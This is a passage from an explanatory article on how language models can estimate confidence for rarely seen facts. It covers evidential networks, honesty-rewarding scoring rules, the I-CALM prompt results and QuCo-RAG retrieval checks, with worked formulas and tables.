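The network calculates a separate n for each input, in three steps:

1. It converts the input into a short list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space.
2. It estimates how densely the training examples cluster around that point.
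3. It multiplies this density by a constant to get n.

The density has to add up to one over the whole space, so raising it near the training examples lowers it elsewhere.

Suppose such a network reads handwritten digits. Its default gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance, and k is 10. For one image, it predicts a 95% chance of a six. If n is 90, the combined estimate is (10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.95)/100, or about 87%. If n is 1, the estimate falls to about 18%, and if n is 0, it equals the 10% default. Charpentier and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, n approaches zero as almost any input moves further from the training data. In their experiments, the network was competitive with other methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

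For factual questions, the density would probably measure how ordinary the question looks rather than whether the network has learned the answer, so an ordinary-looking question about an unknown person could get a high n. The network would need a representation in which learned and unlearned facts are far apart.

### What evidential networks learn to count

Posterior networks belong to a larger family of *evidential* methods, which the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) covers. An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. A narrow distribution is supposed to mean that the network has a lot of evidence.

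Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for many evidential deep learning methods, the distribution with the lowest expected training penalty doesn't depend on the amount of data. For classification, it is the prior updated on exactly 1/λ observations, where λ is the weight on the part of the penalty that discourages overly narrow distributions. The 2020 Posterior Network used λ = 0.00001, so the evidence count that minimises its expected penalty would be 100,000 for every input the training data can contain, common or rare.

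In the credibility formula, n would then be a constant that the developer chooses. Every input would get the same Z, and more data would never reduce the reported uncertainty below a fixed level. A real posterior network won't match this exactly, because its density limits how it can distribute evidence, and it does give less evidence to unusual inputs. Shen and colleagues therefore conclude that evidential networks act as detectors of unusual inputs and measure uncertainty poorly, even where they perform well. They propose training a network to imitate the disagreement among models trained on different resamples of the data, which takes more computation.

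Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, argue that the uncertainty from these methods is only relative. Like page views, it might rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar without supplying a usable n. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) finds that evidential models also can't learn from training examples for which they currently find no evidence. If this often happens with examples about rare subjects, the method would fail on the subjects that most need it.

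### Scores that reward honesty

A model can also learn suitable confidence without anyone counting mentions. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a threshold in test instructions, because a test that gives zero for both errors and abstentions rewards guessing.

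For stated confidence, a developer can use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, and its penalty is the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The slope of the average penalty with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the penalty is lowest when c = p. For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.77 if the model states 90% and 0.05 if it states 5%. If the model instead gained c points for a right answer and lost c for a wrong one, its expected score would be c(2p − 1), and it would do best by stating 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when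 p is below 50%.

None of these scores contains n. The grader only has to check whether each answer was right, and a model that is often wrong about rare subjects loses points for being confident about them. In the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model trained with rewards that had a 60% threshold learned to decline more often as questions became less familiar.

Training can tie a model's confidence only to differences the model can detect, such as whether it is recalling a birthplace or guessing one. The training questions also need to include enough obscure subjects, because if most are about famous people, overconfidence about everyone else adds little to the training loss.

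### Payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested whether describing the payoffs in a prompt is enough, without further training. Their main prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a confidence figure and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the model's probability of being right, a model that maximised its expected score would answer only if p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. When a model declined, the prompt required its best guess, so the researchers could check whether that guess was right.

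They added the parts of the prompt one at a time. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions in PopQA:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 52% |
| Payoffs for right and wrong answers, and a request for confidence | 85% | 49% |
| The same, plus 0.4 points for declining | 69% | 42% |
| The same, plus the five principles | 56% | 36% |

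The full prompt made GPT-5 mini withhold 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. The simpler method of withholding the model's least confident answers until the same share of questions remained did slightly better, with 32% of the remaining answers wrong. I-CALM clearly beat this method on Llama 3 8B, where 52% of answers were wrong with I-CALM and 57% with the simpler method, but only barely beat it on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

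GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to calculate whether answering or declining has the higher expected score. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence it required before answering from 70% to more than 99%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. A reward of 40 points for declining should have stopped it from answering at all, yet it still gave 68% of the right answers it had. The payoffs apparently work more as a hint that declining is welcome than as a way for a developer to set the threshold.

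Zong and colleagues compared common and rare facts using the thirds of PopQA with the most and fewest page views. They counted views of the answer's page, not the subject's, so this is only a rough test of coverage. The full prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers by 11 percentage points for common facts and 12 for rare ones, compared with the prompt that offers no points for declining. The share for rare facts was still 53%.

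GPT-5 mini got better at declining questions about rare facts, but its stated confidence in the answers it still gave about them became slightly less well calibrated. ECE for those answers rose from 0.22 to 0.25, while for common facts it was 0.08 with either prompt.

### Looking the answer up

If a model probably lacks a fact, searching for it is often more useful to the person asking than reporting low confidence. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold they set separately for each type of question.

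Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, replaced page views with counts from the training text of the OLMo 2 models, about 4 trillion tokens. Their system makes two checks:

- **Frequency check:** before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the results to the model.
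- **Pairing check:** after each sentence of the answer, the system checks whether the names that the sentence connects ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

For example, a model was asked to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare, so the system searched and found the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then invented a mother called Anna Żuławski. That name never appears near the director's name in the training text, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

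The next table shows how often OLMo 2 7B gave exactly the right answer to questions that combine several facts in this way.

| Average occurrences of the names in the question | No search | One search for every question | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| 1–10 | 11.1% | 20.5% | 28.2% |
| 101–500 | 23.2% | 21.2% | 32.8% |
| More than 5,000 | 25.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

Accuracy rose by 10 points for names that never occurred in the training text and by 17 for the most common names, so the method doesn't mainly help with rare subjects. Removing the pairing check lowered overall accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 for removing the frequency check. Moving the frequency threshold anywhere between 1,000 and 10 million changed accuracy by at most half a point. As in the calibrator by Ni and colleagues, a count of how often the subject and answer appear together was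 more useful than a count of the subject alone.

The pairing check can miss a false sentence because two names may appear together in a different relation from the one stated, as a film and its producer do. Min and colleagues found that the check missed about half of the false sentences in a sample of wrong answers. In 59% to 68% of the misses, the names occurred together but the sentence gave the wrong relation between them. Searching for the exact relation as well raised detection to about 80%, but the system then made 39% to 51% more searches. The check can also raise false alarms when the training text uses another form of a name, and it has no useful counts for events after the text was collected.

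The counts can come from text other than the model's own training text. With counts from the OLMo 2 text, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-5's chat version from 50.1% to 59.7% on the same type of question. Running the system independently requires about 28 terabytes of storage for the index. The system doesn't produce a confidence figure, and a completed search doesn't justify high confidence, since more than 70% of the system's answers about the rarest names were still wrong.

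### Two equally rare facts

Suppose a model has seen two people's birthplaces equally often, but it recalls one and guesses the other. A confidence estimate based only on how often each birthplace was mentioned would be the same for both. The other methods assign different confidence to the two answers only if they use evidence about the particular answer.

| Method | What it needs | Can it separate the recalled fact from the guess? |
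|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by domain or coverage band | Graded answers | Only if the model's raw confidence already differs |
| Calibrator with counts | Graded answers, answer probability and counts | Yes, if answer probability or the number of pages naming both differs |
| Posterior network | A density over inputs | Only if the two questions look different to the network |
| Rewards for honest confidence | Graded answers for training | Yes, as far as the model can detect the difference |
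| I-CALM | A prompt | Yes, as far as the model can detect the difference |
| QuCo-RAG | Searchable training text | No, but it may replace the guess with the right answer |

GPT-4o mini's results with I-CALM are the most direct evidence that a model can distinguish the rare facts it would get right from those it would get wrong. In the least viewed third of PopQA, it withheld 72% of the answers it would have got wrong and only 15% of those it would have got right. Even so, 57% of the answers it gave were wrong, because it would have got only a fifth of these questions right if it had answered them all.
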